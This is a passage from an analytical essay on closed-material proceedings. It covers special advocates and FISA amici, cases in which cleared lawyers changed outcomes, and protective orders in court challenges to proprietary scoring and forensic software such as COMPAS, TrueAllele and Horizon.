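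| No role for advocates in settlement talks | Refused, but under review |
| In Northern Ireland, no advance written statements from closed witnesses | Refused, as too disruptive to civil procedure there |

The first two changes mostly codified existing practice. The databases and the Belfast office would cost more, and the government gave no completion date for either. Its two refusals concern the periods shortly before a settlement and shortly before cross-examination, when an advocate might have the most influence.

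The government also cited the advocates' own 2021 submission against them. It had praised a "marked improvement" in the support office since 2018 and called its service generally reliable. This is useful evidence because the advocates were campaigning for more resources and had little to gain by saying it. It also suggests that they stopped accepting work three years later less because of the state of the office than because the government had failed to act on Ouseley's report.

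### The refusal to take new cases

Angus McCullough, a King's Counsel who had been a special advocate for over 20 years, stopped accepting new appointments in October 2023 and explained why in UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023). In April 2024, 25 special advocates, more than half of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the attorney general that they had made the same decision. They kept their existing cases, so nobody lost an advocate mid-hearing.

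McCullough's reasons, which he repeated on the UK Human Rights Blog, were mainly about support. He accepted that closed hearings are unfair by nature but would not help to run a system whose avoidable faults the government had known about for years. He mentioned only in passing that pay rates had not changed since 2001. The advocates were giving up paid work, so their complaints are hard to dismiss as self-interested. But their boycott was over staffing and databases, and it does not show how often a well-supported advocate succeeds.

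The government published its reply on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for a general election. The Law Gazette reported that the reply did little to pacify the advocates. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) wrote of "profound disappointment" that the government had rejected some important recommendations.

The refusal put at least one case in doubt. A High Court judge had made an order that could have led to special advocates representing a former civil servant suspected of leaking official secrets, and the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg warned that there might be nobody to appoint. Judges went on allowing closed material, however, and a special advocate represented Huda Ammori in her challenge to the government's July 2025 ban on the protest group Palestine Action, which came more than a year after the refusal began.

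It is unclear how many of the 25 have returned. Briefly's *Unavoidably unfair*, a digest of a Guardian article on Ammori's case, repeats the figure but gives no later count, and the total number of special advocates is not public. The government may be relying on newcomers and advocates who never joined the refusal. In that case, excluded parties still get an advocate but have fewer experienced ones to choose from. In January 2026, officials removed a special advocate's files from her chambers, which is unlikely to have encouraged many to return.

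### Why the judges are more confident

Judges who hear closed cases tend to speak well of the system. In 2010 the Court of Appeal judge called it imperfect but widely trusted by his colleagues. Ouseley, another of these judges, viewed the Act favourably because he believed that, without closed evidence, some good claims would have failed and some bad ones would have succeeded. He saw no reason to doubt that judges could weigh evidence that the excluded party could not answer.

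Ouseley could compare open and closed judgments, which gave him an unusually good view of the procedure. But he had also spent years running such hearings as president of the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, so he was in effect reviewing a procedure he had helped to develop. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) presented this experience as a qualification. The special advocates did not object to his appointment, and McCullough called him eminently well placed for the task.

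Ouseley gave little weight to the criticism from the advocates' side that judges accept the government's reasons for secrecy too readily. He thought it could only reflect the impressions of advocates who had lost the argument. That is a fair warning about advocates' testimony, but judges' accounts are limited in a similar way, because a judge knows which of the advocate's points were persuasive but not what the excluded party would have said about the rest.

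One of the former FISA Court judges Chin interviewed thought an amicus "completely unnecessary in the vast majority" of cases. He relied on the court's legal advisers, permanent staff lawyers who check each application before it reaches a judge. An amicus who admired their work still called the checking repetitive, with the same people using the same forms and "no fresh eyes". The flawed applications to watch Page all passed this review.

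Some of the judges who trust the system know the advocates' complaints at first hand. Mr Justice Chamberlain represented claimants in a closed case before he became a judge. Jeremy Johnson, who gave evidence to the parliamentary committee alongside McCullough in 2012, is now a High Court judge.

Each group's evidence is most convincing when it goes against the group's interest. Ouseley, who defended the procedure, accepted the advocates' account that they were poorly supported. Former intelligence lawyers conceded that amici had done no harm, and special advocates turned down work. The witnesses' views on whether advocates make decisions more accurate are mostly opinions that fit their jobs.

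This evidence includes almost nothing from excluded parties. Most people whom the FISA Court allows the government to watch never find out. In England and Wales, Ouseley invited the ordinary lawyers for excluded parties to contribute, but they sent him nothing. He declined to act on several of the advocates' complaints partly because those lawyers had not confirmed them. The lawyers may have had no complaint, or they may have had no way of knowing whether the advocate had made a difference, since neither a claimant who settles nor the claimant's solicitor ever learns how strong the closed evidence was.

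## Cases in which a cleared advocate changed the result, and cases in which one could not

Excluded parties rarely learn what their advocate achieved, but in a few cases judges or investigators have published enough to show what the advocate read and argued, and what happened next. Dramatic wins and scandals are more likely to become public than routine hearings, so these cases are not a fair sample. They still give a fairly clear idea of which errors a cleared advocate can catch.

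### Security certificates in Canada

In February 2008, Canadian ministers used the law that had just created special advocates to sign new security certificates against five men they accused of links to terrorism. Judges eventually upheld two of the certificates and quashed three.

One of the three was against Adil Charkaoui, whose earlier case had ended the old system. Much of the evidence against him came from wiretaps and informants. His special advocates argued that he could safely see more of it, and in 2009 Justice Danièle Tremblay-Lamer of the Federal Court ordered the ministers to disclose some of it. The ministers instead withdrew the evidence, saying disclosure would harm national security, and conceded that what remained could not support the certificate. The judge quashed the certificate that autumn.

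The advocates won Charkaoui's case without proving any allegation false. They only had to persuade the judge that he could be shown more of the evidence. The ministers then had to either disclose evidence that could expose their sources or withdraw it and lose the case. The evidence the ministers withdrew may have been sound, so the case shows that an advocate can change an outcome, but not that the new outcome was more accurate.

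The case of Hassan Almrei, a Syrian refugee, is better evidence on accuracy. Canada arrested him in October 2001 and held him for more than seven years. In December 2009 Justice Richard Mosley quashed his certificate after closed hearings in which special advocates cross-examined witnesses from the intelligence service. Mosley thought the suspicion had been reasonable in 2001 but that the evidence no longer supported it. He also found that the ministers and the service had breached their duty of candour by leaving out information in their own files that favoured Almrei.

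Those advocates benefited from a 2008 ruling in a second appeal by Charkaoui. The Supreme Court of Canada required the service to keep its original notes and give the judge everything it held on the person, including material that did not help the ministers. The 2015 amendments weakened advocates' claim to that extra material, so some later advocates will not have the same advantage.

The special advocates share the credit for Almrei's win with his ordinary lawyers, who called expert witnesses in open court, where much of the argument took place. Mohamed Harkat also had special advocates with the same powers, but the courts upheld his certificate.

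### The FBI's searches for Americans' messages

The clearest win for amici in a published FISA Court decision concerned record-keeping. In 2018 Congress required intelligence agencies to record every search term they used to look for an American's messages in data collected under Section 702. The FBI proposed to log all its searches together, without marking the ones that concerned Americans.

The court appointed amici for that year's review, who argued that the FBI's plan broke the new law. They also wanted FBI staff to write down why they expected a search about an American to produce intelligence or evidence of a crime before reading any messages it returned. In October 2018, Judge James Boasberg largely agreed, and also held that the FBI's rules, as its staff applied them, violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The government appealed, and in July 2019 the appeal court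 upheld his ruling on the records. The FBI then changed its rules to require written reasons as well.

The government had to report its own mistakes to the court, so the amici did not have to discover the damaging facts in this case. In March 2017, for example, the FBI ran searches on more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems, against the advice of its own lawyers. The amici contributed a legal argument about what the statute required and a practical remedy that the judge could adopt.

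The remedy did not stop the misuse. A later opinion of the same court recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. An amicus's role ends with the review, and the amicus has no power to check whether the agency follows the ruling against it.

### The Afghan data-leak injunction

In February 2022 a British official mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom feared the Taliban because of their links to British forces. Part of the list appeared online in August 2023. The High Court then granted an injunction forbidding anyone to report the leak or the existence of the injunction. News organisations that already knew the story could challenge the injunction but could not attend the closed hearings, where special advocates argued for them.

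Mr Justice Chamberlain decided to lift the injunction in May 2024, and the Court of Appeal reinstated it two months later. The injunction ended on 15 July 2025, after a retired official who reviewed the matter for the government concluded that the list was unlikely to add much to the danger these people already faced.

The special advocates helped keep the injunction under challenge. Without them, the judge would have heard only the government in the closed hearings. They could argue that the secrecy was doing more harm than good, and for a time a judge agreed. But the case depended on what the Taliban knew and would do with the list, and neither the advocates nor the journalists had their own evidence on that. The decisive change came from a reviewer inside the government.

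### Al-Libi and the contents of Rachel Toney's safe

Abu Faraj al-Libi has been at Guantanamo Bay for nearly 20 years. He says that after his capture in Pakistan in 2005 the CIA held him in a series of secret prisons, where interrogators tortured him. He is suing the British government, alleging that MI5 and MI6 sent questions for his interrogators when the agencies knew or should have known how the CIA was treating him. Because Chamberlain put the emails into an open judgment, the case shows in unusual detail how a special advocate won an argument and then suffered for it.

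In June 2025 the government proposed how it would search its files for relevant documents. Al-Libi's ordinary lawyers replied that the proposed searches were too narrow. His special advocates, Tim Buley and Rachel Toney, supported them and added that the government had already searched for documents about the CIA's prisons in earlier cases and should start from those results.

One of the earlier cases was brought by Abu Zubaydah, another Guantanamo detainee, who had settled his claim in July 2025. Toney had been one of his special advocates and still had closed files from his case in her chambers safe. She had twice asked the government to remove some of them because they took up space. She and the government's barristers referred to the Zubaydah disclosure at length in meetings and in a closed hearing in November, and nobody objected to her using it. On 16 December Chamberlain ruled for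 her on the scope of disclosure. He ordered the government to produce a detailed plan and timetable, which he would consider at a hearing on 23 February 2026.

Al-Libi could not have made the advocate's argument, because he did not know what the government had disclosed in someone else's closed case. Her access to secrets helped more here than any instructions he could have given. Chamberlain mentions that special advocates have also used what they learned in one case to spot a breach of the government's disclosure duties in another.

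An MI6 caseworker had asked for the files back in August and stressed that nobody should keep them for use in other cases. The requests became urgent in December and January, once Toney was using the files. On 14 January the Special Advocates' Support Office passed on a demand for their return. Toney answered that she would like to keep them until the February hearing and might take the matter to the judge if the government disagreed.

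In response, lawyers at MI6 and MI5 discussed whether to report her. An MI6 lawyer wrote that she was keeping classified material without a legal basis, and suggested referring her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. An MI5 lawyer raised the possibility of writing to the attorney general, who appoints special advocates.

On 20 January, at 2.08 pm, a security officer from the Government Legal Department emailed Toney to say that staff would collect the files that day. She replied at 2.31 that she was out, that they would need her help to find the right documents, and that she did not agree to them removing any notes she or other special advocates had made. She asked them to come later in the week. The officer had already set off and could not read his work email on his phone.

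Some time after three o'clock, Toney's clerks let three people into the safe: a security officer, someone from the support office, and a member of the team defending the government against al-Libi. They took the Zubaydah files, which they identified by the labels on the spines, and deleted the Zubaydah folder from Toney's secure laptop. They also took some files she held as counsel to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but put them back when they realised what the files were.

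Three days later the department let Toney look at her own papers, but only with security officers in the room. Before she came, one officer told colleagues that she might have been prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act if she had refused to give the material up. She and Buley went to the judge, and on 6 February the government agreed to an order to return everything to her safe before the hearing.

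Al-Libi's barrister argued that the seizure was a deliberate abuse of power, meant to weaken an opponent who was winning. Chamberlain refused to make that finding. He accepted that MI6 had national-security reasons for not wanting its papers used in a second case, though he described those reasons only in general terms. But he found that the urgency "flowed directly" from Toney's use of the papers, and that she had been using them very effectively.

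He criticised the government's conduct in five respects. Officials had treated Toney as a wrongdoer without any basis, and the government's barrister withdrew the suggestion only when the judge pressed him at a hearing in March. Security staff believed that they owned special advocates' notes and could "take back" them whenever they liked. The support office should have resisted the collection and carried out any collection itself; Chamberlain called the opposing team's presence "glaringly inappropriate". Officials had given too little thought to the confidential messages that excluded parties' lawyers send to their advocates, which the other side must never see. Nobody had considered that the safe also held papers from unrelated cases.

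The head of the Government Legal Department, Susanna McGibbon, apologised to Toney and called the episode a "collective failure". The department promised to write new guidance, and Chamberlain postponed deciding on any further action until he had seen it.

No government lawyer read the files while they were out of the safe, because the staff had sealed them in tamper-proof bags, and the files came back before Toney needed them. This narrow success depended on Toney being experienced enough to object, and on the judge having watched her use the papers in his court and knowing that she had hidden nothing. Buley argued that special advocates who do their job well now have reason to fear a referral or prosecution. An advocate deciding whether to press a point will probably care more about that risk than about the officials' motives in January.

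In AI cases, such demands could add to the trouble caused by the taint check. If each advocate has to return everything and start again, only the government will have a record of a scoring system's past errors.

### Apple and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal

In early 2025, according to Carmichael and colleagues, the home secretary wanted the tribunal to keep the existence of Apple's claim secret and leave the hearing off its published list. The tribunal listed the hearing without naming the parties, and in April 2025 it rejected the government's argument that Apple's identity and the subject of the claim must stay secret. Campaign groups brought their own claim soon afterwards, which they could hardly have done without knowing about Apple's.

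Apple's first claim ended because circumstances changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. The tribunal heard argument in September 2026 on whether the government had to confirm or deny that the notice existed. Jason Beer, senior counsel to the tribunal, spoke for the excluded parties in the two sessions held without them.

There was plenty of public evidence. Newspapers had quoted British officials about the demand. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, had announced on social media that Britain had agreed to drop it, in a post with more than three million views. Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to brief Congress. The government relied on a Home Office official's witness statement, served in private, so the campaign groups could not answer it directly.

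This kind of dispute suits a cleared lawyer. Without instructions from anyone, Beer could read the official's account of the harm, compare it with what the newspapers had already printed, and argue about whether one more official sentence would add to the damage. Apple, the party with the most at stake, already knew the central fact, which was whether it had received a notice.

Outsiders still cannot tell how much Beer added. The judgment of 19 November 2026 has a public version, a version withheld from the campaign groups, and a version withheld from both the groups and Apple. The tribunal's rules prevent it from publishing the last two. Apple's barrister and the groups' barrister also argued for openness in the public session, so Beer was reinforcing their case in the sessions closed to the public.

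### What nobody in the room could contradict

Nobody argued against the FBI's four applications to surveil Carter Page. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA, which might have explained some of his meetings with Russians. The later applications continued to rely on a dossier even after the FBI had interviewed its main source and his account had cast doubt on it. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email to say that Page had not been a CIA source, and he later pleaded guilty.

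The inspector general's team examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people, which supports John Cline's doubt that an amicus could have caught the errors. A question about how the FBI had tested the dossier since the last renewal might have revealed the interview, but the altered email would have looked normal to anyone without the original.

British courts had a similar problem with MI5. In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying a violent neo-Nazi who was an MI5 agent and, according to his former partner, had used that status to control her. An MI5 witness wrongly told the court that the service had kept to its policy of never confirming or denying who its agents were. An MI5 officer had telephoned a BBC reporter in 2020 and told him about the man's role, while trying to persuade him to drop the story. The BBC had a recording of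 one of the calls.

The false evidence reached more than one court before the BBC exposed it, and MI5 apologised in February 2025. That July, three High Court judges, led by the lady chief justice, found MI5's own inquiries into it deficient and said there must be another. Cleared lawyers had taken part in closed hearings in the litigation, but they had not been on the phone calls. They could have caught the mistake from the papers only if MI5 had kept a note of the calls and the government had given it to them.

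The reporter could contradict the statement as soon as he noticed it, and he had proof. Most excluded parties have no recordings of their dealings with an intelligence service, and a judge would have little reason to prefer their memory to an officer's signed statement.

The FBI's filter tools, which a FISA Court judge criticised in March 2026, are an example of a third kind of gap. Analysts could use them to narrow a set of intercepted messages to those that involved a particular American. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not log it as one. The problem appears to have emerged in 2024 through the government's own oversight. Amici had won the dispute over search records five years earlier, but they could argue only about the searches the government told the court about. An advocate who relies on written procedures for a piece of software will not learn that staff use it for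 something else.

### Haji Zada and the evidence that nobody tested

The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's first case ended before any lawyer for the excluded party had read the secret evidence. Vladeck recalls that in 2014 he and David Cole, another law professor, had offered the court's procedure as a potentially useful example of the cleared-lawyer model.

Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan, had come to the United States as a permanent resident in 2018 and lived in Texas. Her son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty over a plan to carry out a mass shooting for Islamic State on Election Day 2024. The government accused her of pledging loyalty to the group, indoctrinating her children and supporting the plot, but never charged her with a crime.

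The government filed its application on 15 July 2026. The next day, Chief Judge Joan Ericksen heard its lawyers without opposing counsel and questioned how the alleged conduct fitted the legal provisions they relied on. According to the order Vladeck quotes, their answers persuaded her that the government could use more time to think. A careful judge can therefore find weak points alone, at least in the legal argument.

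FBI agents arrested Haji Zada on 28 July, and she appeared in court in Washington two days later. Beck (2026), in *Dispatch*, describes a confused hearing in which the judge, Ericksen, had to ask the government's lawyer three times to explain the allegations in plain English. Haji Zada's federal public defenders, Matthew Farley and Mary Petras, said that the government did not intend to show them the classified evidence. One had a security clearance, and the other was waiting for one. Ericksen said that cleared counsel had a right to see the evidence. She told the government to file a brief if it disagreed, and warned that she would need a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind.

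The government still refused to hand over the classified evidence "absent an order from the Court", according to the defenders' motion as described in Law & Crime's *'Pillars of due process'* (2026). The defenders said this would force them to argue for her release on 11 August without knowing what the judge had read. Ericksen postponed that hearing. NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S* reports that she told the government to list each classified item and explain why showing it to the defence lawyers would endanger national security. The government had until 14 August to do so, and the defence had another week to reply.

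Even the unclassified evidence came with restrictions. The government offered 177 pages at the first hearing, which Beck calls very few for a national-security prosecution. Kramer, Farley and Petras (2026), in *Request for Public Filing*, complained that the government had marked all its electronic disclosure "confidential", although the protective order reserved that label for sensitive information. Because their motion for her release quoted one of the documents, they needed the court's permission to publish it.

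On 17 August the judge set a new release hearing for the 27th. The order, published as the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *In re Matter of Nazira Haji Zada* (2026), put off the constitutional challenges until both sides had briefed them. It also raised the problem that no agency seemed to have the legal power to supervise Haji Zada if the judge released her.

The hearing never took place. Ericksen postponed it at the request of both sides on 20 August, the day before the defence's reply was due (*Order Continuing Release Hearing*, 2026). Court papers unsealed in September showed that on the same day Haji Zada had agreed that she was an "alien terrorist" and given up her right to fight the case, and that Ericksen had ordered her removal. According to NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026), the government cannot use her admission in criminal proceedings.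 The United States had deported her to Afghanistan by the time it announced the result on 11 September.

No special attorney appears to have seen the evidence. Reuters' *Afghan woman deported from US in first use of secretive terrorism court* (2026) quotes Farley as saying after the deportation that the government had refused to show it to permanent residents "or their attorneys". The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Public Filings* lists documents up to 20 August, including the defenders' motion to see the evidence, but no order whose title suggests the judge granted it. It also lists cover sheets for two classified government submissions, one supporting her detention and the other asking the judge to approve an unclassified summary.

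The request for a summary may explain why no special attorney appeared. As written, the Code gives a permanent resident a special attorney only when the case goes ahead without a summary. At the first hearing the government's lawyer pointed to that part of the Code, though Beck could not see how it affected the defenders' access. If the government's argument was that an approved summary removes the need for a cleared lawyer, it has some support in the text. But the result would be perverse, because in Britain and Canada the gist helps the excluded party to help the advocate, whereas this reading would let the government choose which of the two an American permanent resident gets. Ericksen had leaned against this reading, but she never had to rule on it.

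One allegation suggests what a test might have involved. The Justice Department said publicly that Haji Zada had signed a contract to sell the family home, a sale that prosecutors connected to the plot. NOTUS reports that defence lawyers in the criminal case traced the claim to messages from her son-in-law to an alleged Islamic State recruiter, and that the son-in-law later told the FBI his statements were false. Property records show that the family still owns the house. This does not clear her, since a signed contract can fall through. But the evidence against the claim came from public records and another defendant's lawyers, and a special attorney forbidden to reveal anything to her might not have known to look for it.

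Her concession is weak evidence that the classified case was strong. She made it from a Washington jail, without having seen the classified evidence and before any ruling on whether her lawyers could see it. She also had fewer ways to win than in an ordinary deportation case. The court cannot grant asylum, and Human Rights Watch's *US activates long unused deportation court* (2026) points out that the attorney general, not the court, would decide whether she risked torture in Afghanistan. But she may have conceded because the allegations were true.

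The attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the outcome a win for national security and the rule of law. Lee (2026), in *Dangerous Warning Signs from the First-Ever ATRC Case*, thinks it showed that the court endangers democratic rights. Neither side can point to a tested case. A right to a cleared lawyer does little for a defendant until a judge enforces it, and a defendant in jail may not hold out that long.

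### Where the contradicting evidence was

The advocates in these cases did best when they argued about law or disclosure. An amicus can read a statute as well as a government lawyer can, and a special advocate who has seen the closed documents is better placed than anyone on the excluded party's side to say which ones the court should release. Charkaoui's advocates, the amici in the FBI case and Toney all won such arguments, and the public record shows no help from the excluded party.

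Facts were harder to challenge, although Almrei's case shows that advocates can sometimes succeed. Much depends on where the contradicting evidence is. In Almrei's case it was in the intelligence service's own files, which the courts had opened to the judge and the advocates. Evidence of some of the FBI's errors about Page was also in its own files, so an amicus who could read them might have found those errors, but one who saw only the application had little chance. The BBC's recording was outside the government, so an advocate would not have found it even with full access to MI5's evidence.

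The government's files also do not record why the refused traveller made three trips to the border town, so an advocate could read every classified document in the case and still not find out.

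## What outsiders found when courts let them examine proprietary software

The contractor's files would probably show why the traveller's three trips produced a high score. Defendants, benefit claimants and employees have been asking courts for files like these for years. Courts that grant access usually do so under a protective order.

### How a protective order works

A protective order lets one side in a lawsuit use the other's confidential material but limits who may read it. In American civil cases, the two sides usually negotiate the terms and the judge signs them. At the strictest level, often called "attorneys' eyes only", the opposing lawyers and named experts may read a document but their client may not, since the client could be a competitor. Each expert signs a promise to follow the order, and the company can object to an expert who also works for a rival. Experts often have to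 read source code on a computer with no internet connection, and they return or destroy their notes and copies afterwards. A judge can punish a breach as contempt of court.

Unlike a special advocate, the lawyer who reads the material is the person's own and can still take instructions. Suppose the traveller's lawyer found that the software gave great weight to visits to border towns. Under the strictest order she could not tell her client this, but she could ask about every trip the client had made. A special advocate would need permission from the government or a judge to ask the same question.

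Keeping the secret material from the client also does less harm here than in an intelligence case. Few clients could say anything useful about source code, but they can check the data about themselves, which is seldom a company secret.

### Scores that nobody could check

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and his sentencing report included the scores. The judge referred to them when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis wanted to know how the program weighted its factors and which population it compared him with, but its maker, Northpointe, treated that information as a trade secret.

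In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using COMPAS scores in sentencing did not violate due process. Loomis could see his scores and check the personal information behind them, and studies in other states had found the program reasonably accurate. The court required future reports to warn judges that the program's workings were secret and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. Techdirt's *State Supreme Court Says Secret Software Used In Sentencing Determinations* quotes a concurring justice who wrote that judges may consider a COMPAS score but not rely on it. A defendant would find it hard to tell whether a judge had considered the score or relied on it.

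Loomis could have caught a wrong conviction date by checking his own file, but he could not have learned whether the program overrated the risk posed by people like him. Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had published evidence on that question without seeing the code. Its reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, so a court would have had to decide which measure of fairness mattered.

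A school district in Houston, Texas, used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and relied on the estimates in decisions about bonuses and dismissals. SAS, which owned the program, would not show the code even to the district. After the teachers' union sued, its expert saw part of the code under a protective order but still could not reproduce the estimates.

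*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Sarah Cen, Hannah Ismael and Lucia Zheng, explains why one teacher's score could not be checked on its own. The program calculated all the teachers' scores together, so checking one required the test records of pupils across the district and the state. The district admitted that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

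In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go ahead but did not order SAS to reveal more. He wrote that if a public agency makes such decisions with secret algorithms that people cannot contest, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district then settled, promising not to dismiss teachers on scores they could not verify, though the teachers never learned whether their scores were right. That promise resembles the British rule in *AF*, under which the government cannot rely on allegations whose gist it refuses to disclose.

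### What an expert found in a DNA program

Some crime-scene samples contain DNA from several people, in amounts too small for an analyst to separate by eye. Laboratories use software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the DNA evidence if the defendant contributed to the sample with its probability if the defendant did not. New York City's medical examiner's office wrote its own program for this, the Forensic Statistical Tool.

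In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the program's source code to the defence in *United States v Johnson*. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that in some circumstances the program left certain loci, the places on the genome that analysts compare, out of the calculation. The laboratory's published descriptions had not mentioned this step, and the program's validation studies had not revealed it. According to Cen and colleagues, later work showed that leaving out these loci could overstate the evidence against a defendant.

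The protective order stopped Adams from telling other defendants what he had found. Caproni lifted it in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, and the code became public. By then the laboratory had moved to a different program, though it defended its earlier results. A protective order can therefore help one defendant while leaving everyone else the software has assessed unaware of the fault.

The discovery influenced the next big dispute, *State v Pickett* (2021), in which New Jersey prosecutors relied on a commercial DNA program, TrueAllele, to link a murder suspect to evidence that included a gun. The company, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence expert see the code in the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance and taking notes only by hand. The expert would have had to accept automatic liability of $1 million for a breach and carry $3 million of insurance. An appeal court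 thought these terms made meaningful review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order.

The prosecution had argued that published studies showed TrueAllele to be reliable. The judges noted that Cybergenetics or law-enforcement bodies had done 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that the version used in the case was newer than any tested in the studies the state cited. They also cited the New York audit as proof that code can contain errors that validation misses. *Pickett* allowed the defence to examine TrueAllele, but it did not show that the program had a similar fault.

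### Evidence withdrawn before anyone could test it

Prosecutors who expect awkward questions about software can withdraw the evidence it produced. Michael Williams spent eleven months in a Chicago jail, accused of murdering a man he had given a lift to. The main evidence came from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency* (Rowe and Prior, 2022) reports that the system first classified the sound as a firecracker, with 98% confidence, and placed it about a mile from where prosecutors said the shooting took place. Company analysts later changed both findings. When Williams's lawyers asked for the operating protocols and the analysts' names, prosecutors withdrew the evidence, and the case was dismissed.

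Williams went free, but no court ruled on the system, and police went on using it. As with Charkaoui's certificate in Canada, the right to examine the evidence decided the case, but the case did not establish whether the evidence was sound.

Jin and Salehi (2024) report similar accounts from other defence lawyers in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*. They interviewed 17 people who worked in or with American public defenders' offices, mostly about facial recognition and DNA software. Several were frustrated that prosecutors and companies withdrew software evidence once a judge had allowed the defence to examine it closely. Interviewees also had trouble getting information about how the tools were built and used, persuading judges and jurors that software could be wrong, and finding experts who were available, willing and affordable. Public defenders' offices were short of money, and an earlier national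 study had found that nearly three-quarters of the county-based ones exceeded the recommended caseload.

Accounts from seventeen defence lawyers and colleagues cannot show how often these things happen, and they reflect the defendant's side. Still, the lawyers' and colleagues' complaint about experts is a warning for anyone who wants to extend protective orders to secret cases.

### Where a court opened the whole tool

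An Idaho state department used a formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell without explanation. Recipients sued in 2012. The state at first called the formula a trade secret, but the plaintiffs eventually obtained the weights, the data behind them and the inputs and outputs for each person. The publisher of a questionnaire used in the formula objected on copyright grounds, but the court let recipients use the relevant parts in their appeals under a protective order.

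The plaintiffs also asked for the department's accuracy and bias tests, but there were none. In 2016 the federal court in *K.W. v Armstrong* found the tool unconstitutional and ordered regular testing.

Winning the case did not quickly change the tool. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Idaho had still not fully carried out the resulting 2017 settlement. The study drew 87 candidate disputes from an incident database, earlier research and news reports, and analysed 43 in which people had made specific demands of a company or public body. Institutions resisted in six ways, including secrecy, denying responsibility, downplaying the harm and making small concessions to delay larger ones. When secrecy blocked a technical challenge, as it did at first in Idaho, some challengers did better by arguing that the process was unfair.

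Because the study covers disputes that became public, it probably overstates how often people mount a serious challenge. But it follows some cases over many years, which a list of court judgments would not. In the Idaho case, the delay came after the plaintiffs had seen everything.

The Michigan unemployment cases show that access can come too late to be useful. The court rejected the contractors' trade-secret objection and ordered them to produce records of how the MiDAS software reached its decisions. By then some contractors' mailboxes had been deleted, and the judge excluded the claimants' algorithm expert because their lawyers had broken the rules on disclosing expert evidence. The most damaging evidence came from the state's own auditor general, whose staff reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. The auditors did not need to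 read the code to reach that figure, but no single claimant could have produced it.

### When the public body has not checked either

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after the force scanned crowds in Cardiff with facial recognition cameras. His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said he could not tell whether the software was biased without details of the images used to train it. The manufacturer refused to release those details, citing commercial confidentiality, and the police had never obtained them.

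In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the company's position understandable but held that it did not excuse the force. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their decisions might affect different racial groups and the two sexes, and they cannot delegate this duty to a supplier. The police had broken it because they never tried to make sure the software was free of bias, though the court did not find that the software was biased. Bridges also won on other grounds.

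He won this point without anyone seeing the company's secrets, because the secrecy counted against the public body that had chosen to buy the product. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the same supplier's software for the police, which suggests that secrecy need not prevent testing. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, but at lower settings black people were more likely to be wrongly matched.

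Bridges's expert faced another problem because the police automatically deleted the data of everyone the cameras did not match. They could count false alerts but could not work out error rates for each group in the crowd. Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens describe a similar gap in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*. In Britain's scheme for EU citizens who wanted to stay after Brexit, the Home Office did not keep the automated checks on applicants' residence.

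A Canadian case is closer to the refused traveller's. Immigration officers used a spreadsheet tool called Chinook to review visa applications in bulk and select standard wording for refusals. Chinook could also display risk indicators from a separate analytics system. In *Mehrara v Canada* (2024), applicants argued that the layout had limited the officer's judgment. The Federal Court accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way to organise information and ordered no further disclosure. The department had already deleted the spreadsheets, as it did every day. The judge doubted that this was best practice but did not order a change.

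If a court treated the traveller's score as just another way of displaying the file, no advocate would get to argue about whether the score was accurate. Advocates also cannot examine records that officials have deleted, even with a clearance or a protective order.

### The Post Office's error log

Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting software for Britain's Post Office, was not AI, but it led to the worst British example of courts trusting a computer. From 1999 it showed shortfalls in branch accounts that the people running the branches could not explain. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them, and others went bankrupt making up the difference. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. When Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010, her expert could suggest faults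 but did not have the records to prove them, and she was sent to prison.

About 550 people sued the Post Office together. Their expert, Jason Coyne, worked largely from Fujitsu's internal fault records, including a "known error log" that the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions.

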